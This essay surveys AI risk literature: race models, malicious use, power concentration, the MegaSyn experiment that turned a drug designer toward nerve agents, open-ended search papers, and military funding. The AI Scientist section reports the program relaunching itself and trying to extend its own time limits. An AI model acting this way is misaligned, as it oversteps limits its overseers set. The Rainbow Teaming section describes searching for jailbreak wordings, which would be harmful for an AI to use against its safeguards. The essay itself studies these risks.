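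In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised the authors. A team has reason to take more risk if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the figures in the middle column rise to 80%, 83% and 83%. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to a little over 1%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

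Armstrong and colleagues propose building trust between teams, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and encouraging teams to merge. They don't think anyone can do much about µ, since it depends on the technology, but they do suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team very little. Clune's worry that brutal simulated competition might be the quickest method describes a path with a low µ, the kind they would avoid. But the model also supports AI-GAs in one respect. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work. If progress on AI-GAs is as unpredictable as Clune expects, teams will stay ignorant for longer, which in this model makes them more careful.

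The model describes disasters caused by carelessness. It includes nobody who wants to hurt people, and a rival's success counts as bad only because the other teams dislike the rival. Most people aren't on any team, so the model doesn't account for the power they might lose.

Critics have mostly challenged the assumption that safety slows a team down. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* pointed out that a system may need some kinds of safety to work well in the real world, and a team gains nothing by skimping on those. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Toby Ord uses a different simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, since they would all prefer some alternative, such as agreeing to publish their safety research. The original model is still a standard way to explain the worry, though few people would treat its percentages as forecasts.

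### The 2018 study of malicious use

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the first broad study of people using AI to do harm. Two of the researchers, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, are the colleagues Clune later thanked. The paper defines malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which covers repressive governments as well as thieves. It considers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It excludes races between competitors who mean no harm and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast, although it describes these threats as urgent.

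Their reasoning starts with what AI is like. Once somebody has trained a system, it can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can do the task thousands of times. It can let an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. New methods spread quickly, since other researchers often reproduce an algorithm within days or weeks. And AI systems have odd weaknesses of their own. Brundage and colleagues expect three changes to follow from this:

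- **Existing threats grow.** In spear phishing, a criminal studies a victim and writes a convincing message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled work, so criminals save it for valuable targets. If AI does the research and the writing, more criminals can afford it, and ordinary people become worth attacking.
- **New threats appear.** Most people can't imitate a stranger's voice, but software can. No team of humans could steer every drone in a large swarm. And someone could cause a crash by altering a stop sign so slightly that only a self-driving car misreads it.
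- **The typical attack changes.** Attacks become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and more of them exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* examines threats in three domains. Digital security covers hacking and fraud. Physical security covers drones, robots and vehicles, and is illustrated with a fictional police report. An assassin buys a cleaning robot of the same brand that a government ministry uses and hides a bomb in it. The robot follows the ministry's own robots into the building and cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister and drives up to her. The police trace it to a shop where the buyer paid cash. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked videos. The main concern here is authoritarian states, many of which already hold data on most of their citizens but can't afford to have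 people go through it.

Brundage and colleagues make four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and let possible misuse influence what they work on. The field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security. A wider range of people should join the discussion. On dangerous research, they ask whether experts should assess the risk of some papers before publication, whether a central provider could let customers use a system without seeing how it works, and whether trusted organisations could share some results only with each other. They leave these questions unresolved because openness has clear benefits, and they warn that companies might use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

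Clune partly follows the second recommendation, since he thought hard about whether to publish. The third is nearly the same as the advice Ecoffet, Lehman and Clune gave in 2020, when they pointed to computer security and biodefence as fields that open-ended search could learn from. Brundage and colleagues also name the attackers these practices guard against.

The study looks only five years ahead, so most of it has little to do with general AI. Near the end, though, it describes possible future systems that are very capable, take little expertise to build or run, and have a "just add your own goals" property, so that a hacker or a new owner could give one a dangerous goal. It isn't clear that an AI-GA would produce systems that are so easy to redirect, since Clune expects its products to be hard to understand and control.

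The forecast about imitation has held up well, as the impersonation frauds in the 2026 International AI Safety Report show. The advice on openness has a more mixed record. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced. Yet he also warns that future models could make it easier to create a new pathogen, so he seems to think the worry about misuse was premature rather than wrong.

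### Dictators, oligopolies and OpenAI's promise

In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives much more attention to the enormous damage that armies and monopolies can do without breaking any law. He names four possible sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian governments much harder to remove. It could lead to a war between great powers, perhaps because one sees a chance to strike first or because a crisis moves faster than people can manage. Superhuman AI could have the wrong values, which he considers more likely if laboratories and countries are racing. Constant competition could force everyone to give up more and more of what they care about just to keep up.

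Dafoe's most precise warning about weapons is that autonomous ones would let a dictator crush a protest without the cooperation of soldiers. Normally a dictator needs officers and troops to go along with the order, and sometimes they refuse. The danger comes from a weapon that works perfectly, and it threatens people who live in the country that owns the weapon.

Dafoe also explains how a few companies could end up with most of the benefits of AI. A good service attracts customers, the customers supply data, and the data makes the service better. Developing the service costs a lot, but serving one more customer costs very little, so small competitors struggle to catch up. He worries that this could produce a worldwide oligopoly and that governments would respond by backing national champions.

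Some of Dafoe's thinking about technology is close to AI-GAs. His list of ways AI might improve suddenly and across the board includes a big advance in meta-learning (the automated invention of better learning methods), which is Clune's second pillar. It also includes a breakthrough in algorithms that arrives when there is already a lot of compute to run it on. He cites an earlier paper that Clune co-wrote, about images that fool neural networks. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Dafoe told researchers that paying attention to a risk doesn't mean thinking the technology is bad overall.

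Dafoe offers few firm remedies, because he is setting out questions for others to study. He asks how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, and when a state might close off AI research or compute. He also suggests that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. That might make them more careful, but it would also extend their lead and make a decisive strategic advantage more likely. Brundage and colleagues also show how protection against one of the three dangers can easily make another worse. They expect big technology companies to provide much of the defence against AI attacks, and note that this would concentrate data and power in those companies.

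Dafoe's questions about war remain open. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a later commentary on a proposed national strategy, TheZvi still thinks strong enough AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence.

OpenAI had been talking about power since its early days. According to Fortune (2026), its mission statements for 2016 and 2017 included ensuring that AI's benefits were distributed as widely and evenly as possible. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also said it was worried about a race in the final stages of development. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically happen if that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

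In the race model, OpenAI's promise in its Charter to help a careful rival would remove a team from the race, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers for the same reason. The promise is unusually concrete for a company's commitment about its own behaviour. However, OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help and how much power was undue. The Charter has no specific passage on armies or weapons.

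The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, but by then the company had published newer principles, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* called OpenAI's most prominent statement of intent since 2018. Altman keeps the Charter's concern about power and promises to resist its consolidation in the hands of the few. He expects OpenAI to sometimes need to work with other developers on serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing.

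### The three dangers compared

By 2020, these works had described who might cause each kind of harm and how, and most had at least suggested responses. The founding papers on AI-GAs and open-ended search contain some of the same ideas but rarely describe a person who might cause the harm.

| | Wider risk literature | Founding AI-GA papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use: who?** | Criminals, terrorists, repressive governments | Nobody in particular |
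| **How?** | AI makes attacks cheap, precise and hard to trace | A search comes across something harmful that nobody asked for |
| **Remedy?** | Risk checks before publication, controlled access, habits from computer security | Selective discovery; lessons from computer security and biodefence |
| **Military use: who?** | Dictators and great powers | Nobody in particular |
| **How?** | Weapons that need no soldiers' consent; a temptation to strike first; crises that move too fast | Unrestricted research discovers new weapons |
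| **Remedy?** | Norms, verification and international agreements, mostly as questions | None specific to armed forces |
| **Power concentration: who?** | The leading project, a few large firms, or a state | Organisations in a hurry, with no mention of what they would do with power |
| **How?** | A head start longer than the last stretch of the takeoff; economies of scale | A sudden jump and a huge need for compute, neither of which the papers connect to power |
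| **Remedy?** | Monitoring, joint projects, a promise to stop competing | Wider public knowledge of the risks |

The founding papers address malicious use better than one might expect. In their 2018 study, Brundage and colleagues mostly imagine an attacker who already has a purpose and picks up AI as a tool. The founding papers add the possibility of a weapon that nobody asked for. Their proposal for selective discovery is also more detailed than most of the technical proposals in the 2018 study.

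The gap between the founding papers and the wider risk literature is widest on military use. The founding papers have nothing like Dafoe's point about soldiers who refuse to shoot. But that point applies to any autonomous weapon, whether engineers designed it by hand or an algorithm invented it, so Clune's decision to discuss only the risks unique to AI-generating algorithms is easiest to defend here.

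It is hardest to defend on power concentration. Bostrom compares the length of the head start with the length of the takeoff, and the sudden jump that Clune describes could lengthen the head start and shorten the takeoff.

Compute could widen the lead further. Bostrom warns that when human-level software arrives, there may already be enough hardware to run huge numbers of copies. Clune expects the search for general AI to need vastly more compute than the quick learner it produces, so whoever completed the search would already control enough compute to run a great many copies of the result. Ordinary training also leaves some spare capacity, but a search that trains and discards many learners before it finds a good one would probably leave far more. Clune includes both halves of this argument in his paper but uses them only to estimate how soon AI-GAs might work.

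## 2022 to 2026: malicious use enters the open-endedness papers

In 2022, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, published an experiment that gave advocates of open-ended search a concrete example of misuse to cite. The company uses AI to look for medicines. Its researchers reversed part of the rule that a drug-design program used to score its designs, then left the program running overnight. It produced 40,000 high-scoring molecules, some of them known chemical weapons.

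The program had a fixed goal, so it was neither open-ended nor an AI-GA. But it showed what can happen when someone redirects an inventive search to a bad purpose (in this case a pretended one), a possibility the founding papers had left out. Later papers on open-endedness mention misuse, mostly in a sentence or two, and repeatedly return to accidents.

### A drug designer with its score reversed

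The idea came from the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Every two years it holds a conference on new science that could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and it invited the company to speak there about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, wrote the 2022 paper that followed with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, and his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduce its opening. The four admit that they had never thought about misuse before, even though the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

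The company's program, MegaSyn, generates new molecules, and other models predict what each one would do in the body. Those predictions become a score that guides the next round. Normally a molecule gains points if it looks likely to act on the disease and loses points if it looks toxic. For the experiment, the researchers awarded points for toxicity as well.

According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The researchers had asked for substances similar to a notorious nerve agent, without entering its exact structure. The program generated that agent anyway, along with other known weapons and many new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic. Urbina said the run wasn't any different from things the company had done before.

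Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical boundary just by running the program, and they decided not to narrow the list down or test anything on it. The Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before Urbina and Ekins submitted it. They had already censored that version, but the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details.

Experts disagree about how much the experiment proves. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many dangerous candidates so quickly could still help someone make a weapon faster. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons unreasonable and says the world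 already has enough chemical weapons.

Ordinary drug discovery gives the sceptics some support. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, reports that proposing a molecule takes almost no resources compared with the physics and chemistry that follow. Even a molecule that does well in the laboratory can disappoint later. The drug candidate MRTX1133 binds its target extremely tightly, but its first clinical trial ended early, reportedly because its behaviour in patients' bodies was too variable. The comparison isn't exact, because a poisoner wouldn't care about a medicine's side effects. Even so, the 40,000 high-scoring molecules were far from being weapons, and the experiment showed how easily people can redirect a search.

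### Who sets the score

Whoever sets the scoring rule decides what an inventive search is for. The company didn't have to make MegaSyn more capable, because the same process of proposing molecules and improving on the best ones worked just as well when the scoring rule rewarded toxicity.

It was also easy to repurpose because the company already had toxicity models, built to keep dangerous side effects out of medicines, that could guide a search for poisons. Any safety measure that works by recognising bad results could be misused in the same way, because a test that can distinguish dangerous discoveries from harmless ones can also be used to reward the dangerous ones. Selective discovery, the benchmark that Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman proposed in 2020, depends on such a test.

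The lesson also applies to open-ended search, though less obviously. The search has no fixed goal, but somebody still decides what counts as a good result. POET keeps only courses that are neither too hard nor too easy, and Wang and his colleagues chose the limits. Hughes and colleagues build the choice into their definition of open-endedness. They define an artifact's interesting features as the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about, and they accept that different observers find different things interesting. They give human observers priority, partly for safety. But a poisoner is also a human observer, so a system that kept inventing new poisons, each one surprising but understandable in hindsight, would meet the definition just as well as one that kept inventing medicines.

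A search with a loose goal is poorly suited to anyone who wants a specific result. A criminal group that ran POET for ten days would get simulated walkers that are good at crossing obstacles. MegaSyn was useful for the experiment because it optimized for the properties the researchers specified, which might suggest that open-ended search is a fairly poor choice for criminals.

The combination that Hughes and colleagues recommend could change that. They want foundation models to propose variations and judge which results are new and interesting, and people can instruct a foundation model in plain English. Ekins's team needed models of toxicity to change the purpose of its search. With a foundation model as the judge, a new sentence of instructions might be enough, and the search would then find new things while still following instructions. Hughes and colleagues don't give this warning about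 misuse, though it would be a good, specific one. The same design might also have a safeguard that MegaSyn lacked, because a company can train its foundation model to refuse to judge poisons.

### One sentence on dual use

Hughes and colleagues devote a section of their 2024 paper to safety, organized around the ways knowledge passes between people and AI. They discuss whether people can understand what an open-ended system creates, whether people can steer the system, and whether society can adapt. They mention misuse under the heading of what the AI creates and does, where they write, "Without direction, these creations could be the source of dual-use dangers," and cite the MegaSyn experiment.

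MegaSyn is an odd example to choose, because the researchers directed it to look for toxic molecules, and it found them. Hughes and colleagues may mean only that inventive AI can come up with dangerous things, which the experiment does illustrate. But they use a demonstration of deliberate misuse to warn about accidents, without mentioning anyone with bad intentions.

This is a specific warning about accidents. It depends on an unguided search that creates new knowledge, and Ecoffet and colleagues had made a similar point about free research finding new weapons. Hughes and colleagues add that the danger grows when a system can act on its creations immediately. When they wrote, the best open-ended systems worked in narrow simulations, so a bad idea could not take effect outside them.

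The remedies they suggest come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Safe exploration is meant to stop the agent from doing anything disastrous while it learns. Impact regularisation penalises the agent for making large changes to its surroundings. Like selective discovery, both methods protect careful people from accidents but don't restrain a malicious user.

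Hughes and colleagues also argue that solving these problems would make open-ended systems more useful as well as safer. That seems right for accidents, since a system that people can't understand or steer is both dangerous and of little use to them. For misuse, the two aims conflict, because making a system easier to steer also helps criminals, as it would with the controller that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective effectively while keeping it open-ended. For now, that ignorance provides modest protection against misuse, which research on control would remove.

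They come a little closer to malicious use when they discuss society. They say people must think ahead about how new creations could harm or benefit the ways communities, markets and countries cooperate, and that decision-makers should be ready to change the rules quickly. Their example of what can go wrong is a flash crash, in which a feedback loop makes a market fall suddenly. A fraudster could cause one on purpose, but the passage is about feedback loops and doesn't mention anyone doing so.

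### An automated scientist and its overseer

*The AI Scientist* (2024), which Clune wrote with Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues, is more direct and refers to "significant risks of misuse". The system it describes, also called the AI Scientist, automates machine learning research by using a language model to propose ideas, write code, run experiments, write a paper and review it. The team built it on ordinary language models from several companies, so it isn't an AI-GA. But it borrows from open-ended search, since it keeps an archive of ideas and creates new ones by varying and extending the old.

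The team first describes misuse in the form of a flood of automatically generated papers. Reviewers might not be able to keep up, and bad science might get through. If reviewers also started using the automated reviewer, the quality of reviews could fall. The team therefore says that people must label any paper or review written largely by AI.

The team's own figures show why they worried. The system wrote 59 papers across two of the topics they tried for about $20, or roughly 34 cents each, using the cheapest language model. With the model that produced the best papers, 45 papers cost about $500. Most of the papers were poor, and the automated reviewer gave the cheapest ones an average of a little over 3 out of 10. But someone still has to read a bad paper to find out that it's bad, and the time that takes is worth far more than 34 cents.

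This warning does include a mechanism, which is that one program can do every step from idea to finished paper at very little cost. But it applies to automated research in general and has little to do with open-ended search. A dishonest author could also use an ordinary chatbot to flood a journal with papers based on invented results. Labels wouldn't help much, because such an author would leave them off.

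The team then turns to worse possibilities. The first is that somebody could explicitly use the system to conduct unethical research. The team introduces this with the words "As with most previous technological advances", more or less conceding that the point is generic. The team doesn't describe who might do it or how the system would help, and moves on to unsafe research that causes harm by mistake.

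The paper gives two examples. In the first, somebody encourages the AI Scientist to look for new and interesting biological materials and gives it access to a cloud lab, where robots carry out experiments. It could then create a dangerous virus or poison before people had time to intervene. In the second, somebody asks it for new, interesting and functional software, and it produces malware. The virus example specifies in brackets that this would happen "without its overseer's intent", which rules out deliberate misuse.

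The virus example is specific and more complete than anything in the founding papers. It includes a search for novelty, a laboratory that can make what the search finds, and too little time for anyone to intervene. Deleting the bracketed phrase wouldn't be enough to make it a good warning about misuse, because an overseer who wanted a virus would ask for one rather than wait for an open-ended search to find it by chance. The openness of the search would then matter much less.

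Automation could let a malicious overseer work without colleagues. People who want to do terrible research usually need help, and their helpers may refuse or call the police. Dafoe makes a similar point about dictators, who need soldiers willing to shoot. The MegaSyn experiment ended when two people looked at the results and felt uncomfortable, whereas a system that runs the whole research process would have started the next stage. This danger counts as generic because it would be the same with any AI that could do a whole research project, however its makers had built it. It's still a better reason to worry about misuse than the one the team gives.

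The team also reports bad behaviour by the program itself. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself repeatedly until someone had to step in. When experiments took too long, it sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. The team recommends strict sandboxing, or running the program in a sealed-off part of the computer with little internet access. This protects the user from the program, but it doesn't stop the user from harming other people, because the user decides whether to have a sandbox at all. The team shared its code publicly to show what was possible.

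They end their discussion of ethics by urging machine learning researchers to learn how to make such systems explore in a way that is "safe and consistent with our values". That would protect well against the accidental virus. But it doesn't cover a user whose own values are the problem, and neither does the definition of safety that Ecoffet and colleagues used in 2020.

### The version in Nature

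*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, reports that a newer version of the AI Scientist could work without starting code written by people. The team used it to generate papers for a workshop at a major machine learning conference and picked three to submit. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI but not which ones. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of papers, and the team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

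In a short passage on ethics in the main article, Lu and colleagues say that automated research could overwhelm peer review, inflate people's credentials, reuse ideas without credit, eliminate scientists' jobs, or "conduct unethical or dangerous experiments". The passage doesn't mention the virus or the malware, though the article refers readers to its supplement for more. An article in The Point says that the *Nature* paper includes more ethical considerations than the earlier version because of peer review. Reviewers also influenced the MegaSyn paper, but by removing dangerous details.

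Inflated credentials are the only new item that clearly involves a dishonest person. A scientist could have the system write papers and claim them as original work. This misuse is plausible, but much less dangerous than nerve agents.

The team's precautions were careful and also fit this milder danger, because they protected peer review, the institution the experiment was most likely to damage. The team obtained permission from the conference's leaders, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. They also decided in advance to withdraw every AI-written paper after review, whatever the result, because they didn't want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such papers.

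Meanwhile, the more serious danger was getting closer. Lu and colleagues write that the same approach could work in other sciences wherever machines or people can run the experiments, and they mention rapid progress on automated chemistry laboratories. They also found that the system wrote better papers with newer language models or more compute. The team's poison example in 2024 relied on a hypothetical robot laboratory, but in 2026 they present such laboratories as a natural next step, and the main article now discusses the danger in only part of one sentence. They do call for more research on keeping open-ended AI safe and in line with human values, and cite the 2020 paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman.

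### Seven risks and no attacker

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues wrote the fullest discussion of the dangers of open-ended AI, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025). Most of them work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They write as safety researchers rather than advocates, though they thank Lehman for discussing the paper with them.

Early on, they write that AI safety aims to prevent systems from "being used to cause harm or themselves causing harm". The first half of that aim covers malicious users. They then argue that definitions of safety based on errors don't suit open-ended AI, because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system that keeps producing new things. They instead define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when the results are new.

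Malicious use could fit under this definition, but it isn't among the seven groups of risks that Sheth and colleagues list: unpredictability, the tension between creativity and control, misalignment (an AI pursuing goals that people don't want), results that nobody can trace or reproduce, heavy use of resources, trade-offs, and effects on society. A later version of the paper has a table comparing open-ended AI with other AI on ten points, none of which is about who is using it. Sheth and colleagues say they are concentrating on problems unique to open-ended AI, and Clune could defend his 2019 paper in the same way.

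Their most precise argument is about unpredictability. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition of novelty and assume that a larger prediction error means the observer had given an artifact a lower probability. It follows that, for an observer who has stopped learning, the system will always go on to produce something that seemed even less likely.

Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which is the recipe for a dangerous new virus. People who start the system can't tell whether or when the recipe will turn up. Sheth and colleagues consider this unpredictability only as a problem for people who must avoid every disaster. Criminals couldn't count on getting the virus either, but unpredictability is less of a problem for someone who would be happy with any disaster.

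Some of their other points could be extended into good warnings about misuse. They argue, for example, that an open-ended system can't have as much safety, speed and novelty as its users would like, so people have to limit at least one. In drug discovery, they expect people to accept slower or less inventive searches for the sake of safety. A malicious user can give up safety instead. If Sheth and colleagues are right about the trade-off, a criminal would get faster or more inventive results than a responsible laboratory using the same system. This resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the precautions that make a team safe also slow it down. Sheth and colleagues support the trade-off with examples, not a proof, and some precautions may barely reduce speed or novelty.

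Sheth and colleagues also worry that an open-ended system behaves in ways nobody designed, which makes it unclear whether its developers are responsible for what it does. Small early changes can alter everything that comes later, so results are hard to reproduce. Someone who had deliberately steered a search towards a weapon could therefore claim that the system had found it alone. Investigators who reran the search might get something completely different, and would struggle to prove otherwise. Sheth and colleagues don't discuss this possible excuse.

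One of their remedies closely resembles the MegaSyn experiment. They suggest building a second open-ended AI that specialises in inventing new and harmful things. People could then measure how close the main system's results are to these harmful ones and stop it if it gets too near. This might catch dangers that nobody had thought to list. Missing such dangers was a major weakness of selective discovery. But the second AI would probably also produce a large collection of harmful inventions, and anyone who stole the AI or the collection would not need to reverse the score. The researchers don't discuss how to keep either secure, which is surprising because they work at a centre for information security.

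Sheth and colleagues fairly present two arguments against their position. Too much caution could hold back the field, especially if today's systems can't do much damage, and safety measures may be pointless if open-ended AI is impossible to control. The point about today's systems has some force for misuse, since the impersonation frauds in the 2026 International AI Safety Report didn't need open-ended search. A criminal who can get what he wants by asking an ordinary model has little reason to set up an expensive search with unpredictable results.

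### Searching for ways to attack

In language model safety, people already use open-ended search to look for harmful things on purpose. Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models still comply with some wordings. Sheth and colleagues cite *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), whose authors include Tim Rocktäschel and Jack Parker-Holder, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues. *Rainbow Teaming* is one of several projects that use MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the selective discovery benchmark, to find a wide variety of these wordings. Developers then train the model on them so that it resists similar attacks.

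This is a useful way to defend a model, and open-ended search suits it well. A search for the single most effective attack might find a hundred versions of the same trick. MAP-Elites keeps the best example in each niche, so a developer learns about many different weaknesses. The same collection would also be useful to an attacker, who could use it without training the model to resist those attacks.

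It isn't clear whether the developer or an attacker gains more from the technique. The developer can search before releasing the model, and usually has more compute and better access to it. But the developer has to deal with every weakness that matters, while an attacker may need only one, and a search that keeps finding new kinds of attack could eventually find one the developer missed. The variety of open-ended search therefore directly affects how hard it is to prevent misuse, and a warning about it would be specific to this kind of search. Sheth and colleagues list the technique among the applications of open-ended AI and recommend it as an opportunity for safety research, but they don't give that warning.

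### Restricting the user

Most of the protections in the open-endedness papers restrain the AI, whereas the people behind the MegaSyn experiment concentrated on the user. Several of Ekins's ten recommendations for preventing AI from creating chemical threats limit who can use a program or what they can do with it. A company could put customers on a waiting list while it checks who they are. It could also keep the program on its own servers and let people use it only by sending requests, so that it could limit how many molecules each person received and filter out the toxic ones. Other recommendations include more ethics training for computing students, keeping a human involved, and regulating access to software and expertise.

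None of this is certain to work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature when nobody had shown that the technology made weapons much easier to develop. In his slides, Ekins asks whether publishing the experiment was right, and whether people might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

Controlled access also requires somebody who can decide who uses the search program. A drug company can do that with a program it owns. It's much harder once researchers have published the code, as the AI Scientist's creators did in 2024, because anyone can then run it on their own computer and change the scoring rule. The companies that supply the language models it runs on may then be the only ones who can refuse access, and they can't do that if the user has downloaded the model too.

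Ekins also recommends that researchers disclose in their publications how others might misuse their work, which is the easiest of the ten recommendations to follow. Hughes and colleagues do so in one sentence with a citation, and the AI Scientist's creators do so in a clause about unethical research. Neither disclosure gives a reader who runs one of these systems much idea of who should not have access to it.

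## 2017 to 2026: military funding and military use

The founding papers contain almost nothing about armed forces beyond the remark that unrestricted research might lead to biological or nuclear weapons. Clune has since co-written a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, with Yoshua Bengio and others, which mentions automated warfare as one possible harm. His CV lists a 2023 magazine article on AI-enabled scams, but no comparable article on war. A much fuller statement comes from Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped build the AI Scientist and now wants orders from Japan's defence ministry.

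Armed forces took an interest in this kind of research well before that, and paid for some of it.

### DARPA and the second pillar

In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense, launched a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines. DARPA (2017) compared existing AI unfavourably with human drivers, who get better at handling surprises with experience. It wanted machines that could learn on the job in the same way, within preset limits. DARPA's *L2M*, the programme's official page, explains that defence situations can be unpredictable, so a system that can do only what it was trained for is of little use. According to FedScoop, a news site about government technology, the uses in the first call for proposals included supply chains, logistics and visual recognition.

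DARPA announced its chosen teams in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (May 2018). Clune's CV lists him as principal investigator on a $1,669,969 grant from the programme that year. It is the largest grant on the list with a stated amount. He also co-wrote the proposal for a 2012 DARPA grant of $824,000 for software to help people design things for manufacture. The CV lists no defence funder after 2018.

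The defence agency's programme helped to pay for *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Clune, Stanley and Lehman. They present it as a step towards an AI-GA, contributing to the second pillar, the automatic invention of learning algorithms.

The paper is about catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a second task overwrites what it knew about the first. Beaulieu and colleagues use two networks. One learns to recognise images. The other looks at each image and turns down most of the first network's neurons, so that only a small part of it responds and learns. Training goes round a loop:

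1. A copy of the recognising network practises on one new kind of handwritten character.
2. The researchers test the copy on that character and on a random sample of the others.
3. An outer loop adjusts the starting weights of both networks so that the next round of practice does less damage to old knowledge.

The finished system then had to learn 600 unfamiliar characters one after another, from 15 examples each, seeing every example only once. Afterwards it recognised 63.8% of new examples. The best earlier method managed 18.2%, or 44.2% with a modification. When the researchers shuffled the characters together, so that forgetting was no longer a problem, it scored 71%.

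Sorting handwritten characters is far removed from combat, and Beaulieu and colleagues discuss future work only in terms of harder learning problems. But a drone that has to learn to recognise a new enemy vehicle without forgetting what its own side's vehicles look like faces much the same problem. DARPA did want practical results, and in the programme's second phase it held a session on turning the research into "deployed self-learning systems". The session, described in DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop*, included a talk on autonomous navigation by a researcher from Teledyne Scientific.

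The grant shows that an army might find the second pillar useful, but not that Clune and his colleagues wanted to build weapons or that anything they made was used in one.

### Sakana AI's defence business

Sakana AI is more directly involved. In 2025 it won one of three awards in a competition that the American and Japanese defence ministries ran for 60 companies, with proposals for using AI in biodefence and against disinformation. The defence journalist Corey Lee Bell reports that in March 2026 the company announced it had won a tender from a research institute of Japan's defence ministry for a study of data analysis and decision-making.

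In November, Sakana AI set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense. Jiji Press (2026) reports in *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* that the subsidiary will seek orders for AI to run on drones and in the command and control systems of Japan's Self-Defense Forces. One of Sakana's models is already a candidate for the command systems. The company separated its defense business from the rest to protect classified information more strictly.

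Jiji Press doesn't mention the AI Scientist, and a company can sell an army a fairly ordinary language model. But Sakana AI's website now advertises a defence and intelligence business alongside a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.

Sakana AI has also published a policy on military use that rules out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the company and all its subsidiaries. It defines fully autonomous weapons as systems that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. The company says it enforces the policy through technical design and contract terms.

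For everything else, Sakana relies on Japanese law. Article 9 of the constitution renounces war, a long-standing principle limits the use of force to the minimum necessary for self-defence, and export rules control where military technology can go. The company says it "does not need to reinvent the wheel". As evidence that the law works, it points out that the Self-Defense Forces have guarded allied forces' equipment every year since 2017 without harming anyone.

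That evidence is rather weak, because guarding equipment in peacetime is a poor guide to how an army would use AI in a war. Laws also change. The rule that allows these guard missions was new in 2015, so the legal framework Sakana trusts had recently expanded the role of the Self-Defense Forces. The ban also covers only weapons with no human involvement, so a drone that picks its own targets and gives an officer two seconds to object might well be permissible.

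Even so, the policy is a clearer commitment than anything in the founding papers, since it names a customer and two things the company won't provide to that customer. But it isn't specific to AI-generating algorithms, and would equally suit a company whose engineers had designed every part of its AI by hand.

### Games of pursuit

Armies might also want the third pillar because enemies adapt to their tactics and real wars provide very few examples to learn from. A program that invents its own opponents and battlefields can supply as many examples as the computer can run.

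DARPA tried a version of this in August 2020 with the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered AI pilots, which fought each other in simulated F-16 fighter jets. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot 5–0.

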